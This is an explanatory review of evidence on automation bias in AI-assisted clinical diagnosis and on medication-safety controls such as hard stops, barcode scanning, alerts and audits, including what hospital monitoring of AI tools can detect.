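A product can show the AI's opinion before or after the clinician gives their own. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 US physicians and a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Both groups could then see a summary of where the physician and the AI agreed and disagreed, with comments on each diagnosis.

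Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own opinion first scored 82%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The second group had scored 75% with conventional resources before seeing the AI's answer. On the decisions that matter most for the patient, the final diagnosis and the next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

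Xu and colleagues also compared the two orders. Some participants diagnosed each image alone and then again with the AI. Others started with the AI and reconsidered after it disappeared from the screen. The order did not significantly affect final accuracy among physicians or the public. But more of the participants who saw the AI first were fully deferential, meaning they gave correct answers only where the AI was right. Among physicians given written explanations, the share was 19 percentage points higher. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first.

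The evidence for that recommendation is thin. The 153 physicians were divided among eight combinations of order and explanation, about 19 in each, so a rise of 19 points represents about four people. The measure also counts some physicians as deferential when they lacked the skill to diagnose the two or three images that the AI got wrong. But that flaw should affect both orders about equally, so it does not explain the difference between them.

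In both studies, the order made little difference to overall accuracy, but their results favour different designs. The reliability of the AI's advice probably explains much of this difference. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and their AI alone scored about 90%, so physicians who leaned towards its answer usually gained. In the dermatology study, the AI was wrong in about one case in five, so physicians had more chances to be misled. A hospital that wants the highest average score from a very accurate tool might show the AI's opinion first, while one mainly worried about the tool's rare errors has more reason to ask the clinician first.

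Asking the clinician to answer first can bias a chatbot's answer. In Everett's trial, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the conversation together with the case. The AI had instructions to analyse the case independently, but it often repeated the physician's diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of clinician-first cases, compared with 3% of AI-first cases. This repetition makes the AI less likely to catch a physician's mistake. Software could avoid the problem by generating the AI's answer from the case alone and hiding it until the physician has finished.

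The trial also shows that the order can be unreliable when it depends on instructions. Of the 43 physicians who were supposed to answer first, six did not always follow the procedure, for example by pasting in the case without their own answers. This happened in a one-hour session with a research team member available to help. The AI also left out the summary of agreements and disagreements in 10% of clinician-first cases, despite being instructed to include it. An interface that enforced both steps would have been closer to an engineered control.

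Despite these failures, the structured conversation may have helped physicians use good advice. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and scoring as Goh's trial, in which ordinary access to GPT-4 made almost no difference. But only 8% of Everett's participants had never used a chatbot, compared with 32% of Goh's, so familiarity may explain some of the improvement.

### Making clinicians commit to an answer

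Asking for the clinician's opinion first is one example of a cognitive forcing function, a feature that interrupts automatic acceptance and makes people think. Buçinca and colleagues popularized the idea among designers of AI tools with *To Trust or to Think* (2021). In their experiment, such features reduced over-reliance on AI more than explanations did. People who enjoy mental effort, a trait called need for cognition, benefited most.

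Results in medicine have been less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* cites a 373-participant study of psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, in which three forcing functions failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations. They were especially ineffective for people with a low need for cognition, who may be the most likely to accept advice without thinking.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (November 2026), Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues tested 48 participants (30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students). Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then made it steadily worse. It was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.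 They also paired each of the last ten sounds with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

Half the participants classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer and could then change their minds. The other half saw the AI's answer first. Judging first did not improve performance overall. The AI was wrong on all of the last ten recordings, and on these the group that judged first got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. There were only two possible answers, so every mistake on these recordings agreed with the AI.

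The forced group's first answers about heart sounds were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, but participants then abandoned some of the correct ones. Their confidence in their own judgement had fallen faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% led people to blame themselves when they disagreed with the AI. Each forced judgement may then have given them another reason to doubt themselves.

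This matters for two other ideas. One, based on the Berlin experiments, is that clinicians who have to enter a reading will at least take in the evidence. The heart-sound experiment supports that, but it also shows that people can take in the evidence correctly and then defer to the AI anyway. The other idea is to show physicians the tool's accuracy, as the first cue in the confidence-signal trial did with ChatGPT's accuracy on medical tests. Such a figure can restrain trust while it is correct, but it gives false reassurance after a malfunction, so someone has to keep measuring the tool's accuracy and updating the number.

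Only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI was failing, and 18 reported it when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Schlicker and colleagues conclude that hospitals and developers should use monitoring tools to look for malfunctions.

With 24 people in each group, the experiment is too small to establish that forced judgement does harm. A real tool would also rarely deteriorate so quickly or be wrong ten times in a row. But the result gives reason to doubt that recording a first opinion is a dependable safeguard.

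### Time pressure

Clinicians often have less time for each case than volunteers in a trial. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) examined how a time limit affected 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate shown. They had limited time for half the images in each round.

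The AI improved the experts' estimates on average. It also led to automation bias at a rate of about 7%, counting cases in which an expert abandoned a correct first estimate to follow wrong advice. These reversals were no more common under the time limit, but the resulting errors were larger. Experts also moved their estimates further towards the AI's when they were short of time.

Rosbach and colleagues measured this pull by treating the expert's final estimate as a weighted average of their first estimate and the AI's. An expert who first estimates 40%, sees an AI suggestion of 60% and settles on 50% has given the two equal weight. In the experiment, the AI's estimate carried nearly as much weight as the expert's own, and its weight increased under the time limit. Experts relied on it less if they were more experienced or had been confident in their unaided estimates.

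The experiment points to a problem with any design that takes extra time, although it did not test an interface change. In Everett's trial, physicians who answered before seeing the AI took about 57 seconds longer per case than the AI-first group. That difference could be due to chance, but over 40 cases it would add up to 38 minutes. If a hospital introduces such a design without reducing workloads, it may add to the time pressure that makes clinicians rely on the AI. An accurate traffic light has a practical advantage over forced judgements and long explanations because it takes little time to read.

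### One session and months of use

Of these designs, the confidence signal has the clearest evidence of benefit when the advice is wrong, but that evidence comes from a single trial. Withholding showed a partial benefit under nearly ideal conditions. Explanations can improve average accuracy, but in the Wuhan experiment they made wrong advice more persuasive. Asking clinicians to answer first may preserve some independence, but no study here found that it improved their final accuracy.

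None of these trials tested a design over months of routine use. The confidence-signal session lasted 75 minutes, Jabbour's survey took about 20 minutes and Everett's session lasted an hour. The pathology experts took part twice, but only once with AI. Any benefit could shrink as the novelty wears off, and clinicians might learn to ignore the traffic light. They might also improve with practice, as the results for experienced users in Jabbour's study seem to suggest.

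In a longer trial, identifying the wrong recommendations would be a bigger obstacle than collecting enough of them. The 72 physicians in the confidence-signal trial received 216 wrong recommendations between them. If they each saw 100 outputs a week from a tool that was wrong 1% of the time, they would receive about as many in three weeks. But the researchers knew which recommendations were wrong because they had altered them. In a clinic, someone would have to establish the correct diagnosis for each patient, which may take months or require a further test. Errors are easier to identify in prescribing software because many dangerous orders break a known rule, and hospitals have been able to study hard stops in everyday use.

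## Medication safety: built-in stops compared with policies and training

For decades, hospitals have tried to prevent the same medication errors using warning labels, policies and courses as well as physical barriers and software that blocks orders. Unlike the trials of AI displays, their experience covers real patients and months or years of use.

### Vincristine and the minibag

Vincristine is a cancer drug that clinicians give into a vein. Injecting it into the fluid around the spinal cord by mistake usually kills the patient. The mistake is easy to make because some of the same patients also need other drugs injected into that fluid.

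For many years, hospitals relied mainly on warnings. CancerNetwork reported that the errors continued in the United States despite special labels and a strict dispensing standard, and that the UK had recorded 14 cases since 1975. FLASCO's copy of a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) notice, *FDA Updates Vinca Alkaloid Labeling for Preparation in Intravenous Infusion Bags Only*, mentions a 2007 World Health Organization alert and two rounds of stronger label warnings.

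As a physical barrier, the pharmacy supplies vincristine diluted in a minibag (a small infusion bag) instead of in a syringe. The bag holds too much fluid for a spinal injection and has no plunger, so a clinician who mistakes vincristine for a spinal drug is unlikely to inject it into the spine. ECRI's *Due to ISMP advocacy, vincristine labeling and packaging changed* counts more than 140 known deaths involving syringes and no reported wrong-route errors with minibags.

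These figures are counts of reports, and nobody has published how many doses patients received by syringe or by minibag. Syringes were also in use for much longer. But the difference is large and the mechanism is obvious, so the minibag very probably prevented deaths that the warnings had not.

Nothing physically stops a pharmacist from filling a syringe, so introducing the bags took governance, with each hospital adopting a policy of using them. ISMP made this one of its first recommended best practices in 2014, and the FDA acted against syringe preparation in 2020. In a 2021 survey cited by the Joint Commission (2023), which accredits US hospitals, 94% of hospitals said they complied fully. But only pharmacy staff have to follow the policy, not staff at every bedside.

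The barrier also prevents little useful treatment, because no patient ever needs vincristine in the spine. Other physical barriers share this advantage but don't stop every error. Spinal equipment now comes with connectors that do not fit intravenous lines, so a nurse cannot attach the wrong tube. *Refractory Status Epilepticus Following Erroneous Intrathecal Injection of Tranexamic Acid* calls this barrier simple and effective but warns that it may not prevent a mix-up between vials. If an anaesthetist draws the wrong drug into a spinal syringe, the syringe will still connect. To prevent vial mix-ups, the paper recommends separate storage, more distinctive packaging and an independent double check.

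### A hard stop for two drugs

Warfarin prevents blood clots, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole is an antibiotic. Taking them together makes bleeding much more likely, but some patients need both. At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, pharmacists already had a policy of phoning clinicians who prescribed the combination. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial that compared this policy with a hard stop. The trial was close to a direct test of an engineered control against an administrative one.

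From August 2006, the researchers assigned almost 2,000 clinicians at two hospitals, most of them resident physicians, to one of the two arrangements. Half continued to receive phone calls. For the other half, the software blocked the second drug and displayed a message that the combination was "completely prohibited except in cases of urgent need". These clinicians could override the block by phoning the pharmacy or by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

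The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded successfully to 111 of 194 alerts (57%) with the hard stop. In the phone-call group, they did so in 20 of the 148 cases (13.5%) where the software would have fired. The hard stop worked best in its first three months and then became steadily less effective, although the two groups still differed at the end. This engineered control therefore had a weakness that is a common objection to training, which is that its effects fade.

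The trial was planned to last seven months, but the university's ethics board stopped it early because the hard stop had disrupted the treatment of four patients. One waited three days for the antibiotic, another waited one day for warfarin, and a third waited three days for warfarin. The fourth, who was critically ill, did not receive the antibiotic to prevent pneumonia, even though the software allowed an exception for that use. Their records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. Before the trial, the same board had been so confident in the alert that it questioned whether it was ethical to withhold it from half the clinicians.

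In the trial, the hard stop changed prescribing far more than the phone calls did, but the trial does not show that patients were better off, because the researchers did not compare how many of them bled. The 194 alerts concerned 52 patients, so the four disruptions affected about one patient in 13. If one in 20 patients on both drugs had a serious bleed (an invented figure), keeping all 52 off the combination would have prevented two or three bleeds. Strom and Schinnar considered it unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms.

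The researchers found the four cases only because the ethics board had required them to review the effects every month. A hospital that installed the same hard stop without such a review would have seen prescribing improve but might have missed the delays. According to HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom concluded that hospitals should use hard stops "extremely judiciously", in situations with no alternative. Strom's example was a stop that, like the minibag, would block something that is almost never right: prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, to a pregnant woman.

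Evidence of patient benefit is also weak for drug interaction alerts in general. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) pooled eight studies with 43,413 patients. The alerts modestly changed prescribing, but the studies did not show that the alerts reduced the harmful interactions they targeted (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34). The interval includes both a useful benefit and some harm. These alerts have not been shown to protect patients even after decades of use, although safety engineers rank software changes above training.

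### Barcodes on doorjambs

Many hospitals use barcodes to catch medication errors at the bedside. The nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug, and the software warns of any mismatch with the prescription. Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied how staff at five US hospitals actually used these systems. They watched nurses give drugs, interviewed staff, joined safety meetings and analysed the software's logs.

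Researchers found 15 kinds of workaround for barcode medication scanning. Some nurses stuck copies of patients' barcodes to doorjambs, supply cupboards and scanners, or wore them on belt rings. They could then scan a copy without going to the bedside, and the log would show a correct check. Others scanned one packet twice instead of scanning two packets, so the system would not catch the error if the second packet held a different dose.

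Most of the 31 causes were practical. Carts did not fit through doors, batteries died, and patients chewed or soaked their wristbands. Some barcodes were unreadable because they were covered by labels reminding staff to scan them. In one month at four of the hospitals, nurses bypassed the scan for 10.3% of drugs and 4.2% of patient identifications. These figures include many cases where scanning was impossible, so they do not measure carelessness.

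The systems still caught errors. Over a year at the same four hospitals, 23,828 mismatch alerts apparently led staff to change the drug or the patient, or nearly four per 1,000 checks. Koppel and colleagues did not measure how many of these errors would have harmed someone or how many errors the workarounds let through.

The barcode systems also created automation bias. Hospital policy required nurses to read the label and compare it with the prescription before scanning, but some relied on the scanner alone. If the pharmacy has put the wrong barcode on a drug, the scanner will approve it, and a nurse who has stopped reading labels will not notice.

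Koppel and colleagues did not reject training, but they doubted that repeating the rules or adding more would reduce workarounds, and recommended making the safe procedure easier than the alternative. Education based on their early findings helped staff use the equipment more efficiently, while changes to the software and to hospital policies reduced several workarounds. Training can teach a nurse which of three barcodes to scan, but physical problems, such as a cart that doesn't fit through a door, need other fixes.

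For AI tools, the doorjamb barcodes are a warning about any required step that software records but cannot verify, such as a radiologist's first reading before the AI's marks appear. To find out whether staff carry out such a step, the hospital would need to observe the work as well as read the log.

### Alerts that clinicians dismiss

Most prescribing alerts are weaker than a hard stop because the clinician can dismiss them by choosing a reason from a list. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found that physicians overrode 90% of interaction alerts. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reported an override rate of 79.8%. Overriding an alert is often the right decision, and estimates of the share of overrides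 that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%.

In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) examined all 101,492 drug allergy alerts that prescribers saw at a large Alabama hospital in 2023. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Only about one alert in ten concerned the drug listed in the patient's allergy record, while the rest concerned related drugs. In 52% of cases, the patient had already received the prescribed drug after the allergy was recorded.

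With so many false alarms, the alerts no longer helped prescribers tell serious risks from minor ones. Prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions, almost the same share as for other alerts. Physicians told the researchers informally that they often expected an alert and picked a meaningless reason, such as the default. Requiring clinicians to give a reason is one of the interface controls proposed for AI, and this experience suggests that they will do so without thinking if they have to do it too often.

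Masud and colleagues estimate that the hospital could suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts by checking which drugs each patient has already tolerated. Without that kind of review, this interface control had come to do little except add a click.

Infusion pumps have both soft limits, which a nurse can override, and hard limits, which a nurse cannot. Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Users overrode 92.9% of soft-limit alerts. Hard limits produced only about 7% of all alerts but accounted for 68% of the recorded cases in which a user reprogrammed the pump.

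The comparison is biased in favor of hard limits. Souza and colleagues, who work for the manufacturer Baxter, counted every hard-limit alert as a reprogramming, although users can also respond by leaving the pump's safety software. Users ran 542,051 infusions, about 4%, without that software, whether or not an alert prompted them to. The data also do not show how many of the original settings were dangerous.

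### When the alert is wrong

Clinicians who override nine alerts in ten have learned from experience that these alerts are usually unhelpful, which may be why they do not seem prone to automation bias. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, by Lyell and colleagues, found that people who expect the alerts to be right behave differently.

In one study, 120 Australian medical students in their final two years prescribed for nine fictitious patients. Every patient's list included one drug that was clearly dangerous for that patient. For three patients the software gave no alerts, for three it correctly flagged the dangerous drug, and for three it missed the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one instead. The students knew that the alerts were occasionally wrong and had instructions to always check them against a drug reference, which they could open from the same screen.

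| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

The wrong alerts increased both kinds of error. Interruptions and longer drug lists made no clear difference to the bias, so a quieter ward might not have helped. The instruction to check, an administrative control, did not prevent the errors. It may have reduced them, but there was no group without the instruction for comparison.

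Only seven of the students had any training in electronic prescribing, and experienced doctors would probably miss fewer dangerous drugs. The students could at least override the wrong alerts. If the software had blocked the safe drugs, even students who had checked the reference and knew the alert was wrong could not have prescribed them without a workaround. A hard stop therefore makes a correct rule more effective but also increases the harm from a wrong one, as it did for the four patients in Philadelphia.

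Lyell and colleagues concluded that earlier measures against automation bias, including training, prompts to verify and exposure to failures, had little success. That conclusion is somewhat too negative, because some kinds of training did reduce errors in simulator experiments.

### What hospitals choose after an error

Hospitals mostly respond to medication errors with training, even when they formally investigate them. *Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) examined 214 investigations of serious incidents at Hong Kong's 43 public hospitals and institutes over two years. Of these, 137 (64%) involved medication errors that could have caused death or permanent harm. The review classified the 760 recommendations using an adapted version of the Veterans Affairs hierarchy.

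Of the recommendations, 82% were rated weak, 15% medium and 2% strong. Training and education made up 61%, while only two of the 760 recommendations were for forcing functions or similar engineering controls. Yet education and training accounted for only 87 of the 504 causes the investigators had identified. They often recommended training for problems they had not attributed to a lack of knowledge.

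In one recurring error, patients received drugs they were allergic to because staff had typed their allergies into the electronic record as free text, which the software could not check against new prescriptions. Some investigation panels recommended training staff to check allergy histories, and others recommended converting the free text into entries the software could read. Conversion addresses the cause, but it would also produce more alerts, with the risk seen in the Alabama figures.

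Kwok and colleagues attribute the preference for training partly to a lack of expertise in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together. Practical obstacles to changing the software also contributed. All the hospitals share one clinical system, and changing it requires consultations, committee approvals and technical tests that usually take months, if not years, whereas a panel can arrange a talk for its own department straight away.

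The review did not check whether any recommendation reduced harm, so the popularity of training in Hong Kong is evidence that hospitals find it easy to do, not that it works. Some of the recommendations rated weak were for further study, which may have led to stronger measures later.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Medication software can block an error because it can check the order against a reference. Pharmacists can list dangerous drug pairs in advance, and a barcode either matches the prescription or does not. Plausible wrong diagnoses cannot be listed in this way, because the same diagnosis may be correct for another patient, as when an AI tool calls a benign thyroid nodule suspicious. A hard stop can make the endocrinologist open the previous scan or enter a reading, but it cannot check whether the diagnosis is right. Experiments with forced reflection have had mixed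 results.

A stop that cannot detect errors also interrupts far more correct work than one that can. In the invented example, 500 of 10,000 AI outputs are wrong, so if every output required a check, 19 checks in 20 would be on correct ones. At 30 seconds each, the checks would take 83 hours. Checking only the 1,000 most doubtful outputs would take about eight hours, and one check in five would find an error, but 300 wrong outputs would go unchecked.

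The comparison holds for some AI errors. An ambient scribe may record ten times the maximum dose of a drug, or a drug that the patient is allergic to, and ordinary prescribing software can catch both errors with fixed rules. The summary that wrongly recorded diabetes for a healthy London patient also contained an invented hospital address. Software that checked the address against a list of real hospitals could have rejected the summary before anyone had to judge whether the diagnosis was plausible.

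Such rules need more upkeep for AI than for drugs. Vincristine will remain dangerous when injected into the spine, so the rule against injecting it there will stay correct. But an AI tool may start making different errors after an update or when a hospital uses it on different patients, and a rule written for earlier errors will not stop the new ones until someone notices them and updates the rule.

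## What hospital monitoring and audit of AI can detect

To notice when an AI tool starts making new errors, a hospital can review a random sample of cases, track how often clinicians agree with the tool, collect incident reports and follow up patients. It can suspend the tool if the results are bad enough. The law requires some monitoring.

These measures mostly find an error after a clinician has acted on it. In NHS breast screening, the second reading comes before the patient gets a result. This is practical partly because readers get through about two women's mammograms a minute, according to the trial protocol *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*. Most hospitals could not have a second doctor repeat every consultation, so they review a sample of finished cases instead. A review the next morning may still allow the hospital to call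 a patient back in time, but a quarterly audit mostly protects other patients.

### How many cases a hospital would have to review

Suppose clinicians accept a wrong output in 3% of cases, as in the invented example of 10,000 outputs. A random audit of 100 cases will probably include a few of these errors, and the chance that it includes none is about 5% (0.97^100). But if a serious error occurs in one case per 1,000, the same audit has about a 90% chance of including none. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the hospital would have to review about 3,000 cases, which would take 500 hours at ten minutes each.

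Finding out whether a safety measure has worked takes even more cases. In the invented example, training reduced accepted errors from 3% of cases to 2.25%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, a hospital would need to review about 7,100 cases before the course and another 7,100 after it. A hospital that relies on training to make up for a weak product will therefore rarely be able to tell from its own audits whether the training is working.

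These calculations assume that reviewers recognise every error they see. Evidence from Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, suggests they may not. Most of Penda's patients are treated by clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. In February 2024 Penda introduced AI Consult, which uses a language model to comment on an officer's notes during a visit. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, report that Penda's quality team audited 100 random cases early on. The team rated 99 of the outputs on a scale from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding), and none scored below 3.

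Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The physicians found actively harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes. Officers may already have been planning some of those 67 actions, but the figure suggests that they often accepted bad advice.

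Chance is unlikely to explain why the audit found no harmful outputs. If 7.8% of outputs had been harmful, only about one in 3,000 samples of 99 would have contained none. Either the tool or its use changed between the two reviews, or the reviewers applied different standards. Different standards are plausible, because physicians often disagree about what counts as an error. In a later study by Korom and colleagues, two physicians independently rated each of 1,387 visits. Their agreement on whether the treatment contained an error scored 0.22, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A larger audit would not resolve such disagreement, but outside reviewers and clear examples of each kind of error might help.

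Hospitals can also concentrate on cases that are more likely to contain errors. In *Screening for Missed Opportunities for Diagnosis in the ED*, Marks, Gibney and colleagues (2026) used electronic triggers and language models to look for missed diagnoses in emergency departments. A trigger might select every patient who was sent home and then admitted within a week. If one in 50 of the selected cases contained the serious error, reviewing 150 would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. But a trigger misses errors that leave no such trace, and hospitals cannot tell from the selected cases how common the error is overall.

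### Why agreement rates mislead

Software can easily count how often clinicians accept its outputs, which makes the agreement rate a tempting measure of safety. The table shows this rate for three hypothetical clinicians who each see 1,000 outputs from a tool that is right 95% of the time.

| Clinician (invented figures) | Agreement with the tool | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected |
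|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every output perfectly | 95% | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 50 | 0 |
| Rejects only correct outputs | 95% | 50 | 50 |

The best and worst clinicians agree with the AI at the same rate, and the one who never checks its output has the highest rate. A sudden change in the rate is worth investigating, but a steady rate is not very reassuring. In Schlicker's heart-sound experiment, participants still agreed with the AI on more than a third of the recordings after it started getting every one wrong.

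Penda used a more refined measure with a similar weakness. Version 2 of AI Consult, introduced in January 2025, checked each visit automatically. It showed a green tick, a yellow bell for moderate concerns, or a red pop-up that the officer had to acknowledge before going on. Managers tracked how many visits each officer "left in red", meaning the tool's final response on some part of the visit was still red. They told officers how they ranked against colleagues and recognised those who used the tool well. The "left in red" rate among officers with the tool fell from 35–40% to 20%, and at least a tenth of these officers reached zero.

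An officer could reach zero on the managers' measure by correcting real problems or by doing whatever the tool advised. In a later trial of AI Consult, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 outputs behind red alerts. The panel rated 918 as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. An officer who rightly resisted one of those 42 would have scored worse on the managers' measure. Because most of the advice was good, encouraging officers to follow it probably prevented more errors than it caused, but the measure would have improved in the same way if the advice had been bad.

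The colours were informative. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the tool's final response on treatment was red and 34% of those where it was green. But 34% is still a high error rate, and an officer who took green to mean there were no errors could easily have made an omission error.

### Incident reports and patient outcomes

In the ten weeks that Korom and colleagues studied version 2, patients made nearly 40,000 visits and staff filed 12 patient safety reports. Physicians reviewing a sample of these visits found clinically meaningful treatment errors in roughly half. That rate may partly reflect a strict standard. UCSF's *AI-based clinical support in the real world* warns that unusually high baseline error rates and a non-standard measure of diagnostic errors may have inflated the tool's reported benefit. Even so, the reports evidently covered only a tiny fraction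 of the errors. Clinicians can't report that they accepted a wrong output if they didn't notice it was wrong.

Reports are more useful for understanding individual cases, if the software keeps good records. One report concerned an infant who died after arriving with vomiting, fever and low oxygen. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the infant's breathing. Investigators could not tell whether the officer had seen them, because the software did not then track acknowledgements or display red alerts reliably.

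Patient outcomes can mislead too. Penda phoned patients eight days after their visits and reached about 39% of them. Among those treated by officers with AI Consult, 3.8% said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients who received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who did not (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted. If Penda had taken visits to other providers as a sign of poor care, it would have drawn the wrong conclusion about prescribing.

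The later trial measured outcomes more thoroughly. Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and analysed 9,347 patients. Treatment failure included unresolved symptoms that brought the patient back, unplanned emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. Within 14 days, it occurred in 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of those whose officers did not. After adjusting for differences between officers and clinics, the researchers found lower odds of treatment failure with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the result is compatible with no effect.

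The trial started four days after the earlier study ended and ran in largely the same clinics. Some officers in the control group may already have learned from the tool, which would have hidden part of any benefit.

Researchers would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on hospital admissions or deaths. A single hospital is therefore unlikely to see a small increase in deaths in its own figures. Published research offers limited help because only four of the 26 studies on treatment decisions and planning in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* measured outcomes for patients in real care.

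### Planting errors on purpose

Airport security has a similar problem because screeners almost never see a real bomb, so airports cannot rely on real cases to learn who would miss one. Threat image projection software inserts pre-recorded images of prohibited items into X-rays of passengers' bags. The screener then sees a message revealing a missed item or confirming a successful detection. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, examined whether the results could be used to assess individual screeners.

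A hospital could apply the same idea to AI. The software would occasionally show a clinician an output that the hospital knows to be wrong, record the response and reveal the test before anyone acted on it. Qazi's team planted errors this way in its trials, using fictitious patients.

Planting errors makes measurement much easier. If a tool is wrong 5% of the time, reviewers would have to check about 2,000 random cases to find 100 wrong outputs, and work out the correct answer in each case. If the hospital plants 100 errors, it already knows the correct answers. If clinicians accepted 60 of the 100, the true acceptance rate would probably be between 50% and 70%. The tests would also give clinicians direct experience of the tool failing, which protected students in the Berlin experiments better than a warning did.

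Testing staff with deliberately false AI output is a governance measure, but a hospital can't introduce it with a policy alone. The software has to insert the false output, keep it out of prescriptions and records, and reveal it at the right moment. If the software fails to reveal it when the test uses a real patient's record, the test could cause harm. Using fictitious patients is safer, but staff can more easily tell that it's a test.

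*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* cites a report that airport screeners recognise some projected threat images as artificial. In the study, screeners rated 600 images for visual flaws and for unrealistic scenarios, such as a threat placed where it would be too easy to find. If clinicians learned to recognise planted errors, the tests would overstate how careful they are. Planted errors can also test only for mistakes that somebody has thought of. Frequent tests could make clinicians distrust correct outputs, so the hospital would need to track wrongful rejections as well.

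### Training, coaching and software at Penda

Monitoring helps only if somebody acts on the findings, and Penda acted on its findings in several ways at once. The first version of AI Consult gave advice only when an officer clicked a button, and officers used it in about 60% of visits. Version 2 needed no click, and this interface change extended the checks to the remaining visits.

Penda gave version 2 to a randomly chosen half of its clinical officers. They received training at the start but no organised follow-up during the first month. For the next seven weeks, respected colleagues and branch managers coached them one to one, discussed real cases in which an alert had helped, and gave them the individual feedback on visits left in red. The table shows how much lower their error rates were than those of officers without the tool.

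| Type of error | Reduction in first month | Reduction in next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choice of tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors in the first month could have been due to chance. Korom and colleagues regard the later improvement as evidence that active support helps. This is plausible, particularly because officers acted on few of the red alerts in the first month, even though the design required them to acknowledge each one.

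But Penda was also fixing the software that month. The tool had become slow when many officers used it at once, and engineers cut its average response time to under three seconds. They also changed the instructions that determined which problems triggered an alert, after officers complained of irrelevant alerts. The later period therefore combined coaching with better software and more practice. The difference between the two periods is also uncertain. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests that a gap this large in treatment errors would arise by chance about 7% of the time. To isolate the effect of coaching, Penda would have had to randomise coaching among officers using the same software. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

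The later trial added no incentives for using the tool. Reviewers rated diagnoses and treatment plans as more appropriate when officers had the tool, but those officers often did not act on good advice. In the 1,000 red-alert cases, they followed the advice fully in 19.5%, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The expert panel considered their decision justified in only 28.4% of cases. Because most of the advice was sound, the main problem was probably that officers relied too little on the AI, and a general course on the dangers of automation bias might have made this worse.

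### When doctors stop opening the tool

Doctors' use of a system can also decline over time. One emergency department tried a decision support system called SHAKED for four weeks in one of two parallel units. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that doctors' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study, which covered 1,138 patients. Reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, so poor advice does not seem to explain the decline, although 100 outputs are too few to rule out rare errors.

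The odds that a doctor would open the software fell by 28% with each extra hour on shift. If that rate held throughout a shift, a doctor with an even chance of opening it at the start would have about a 7% chance eight hours later. Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, but the department may also have been busier later in shifts. The odds of doctors using the software were about three times as high for radiology consultations, so they had not rejected it altogether.

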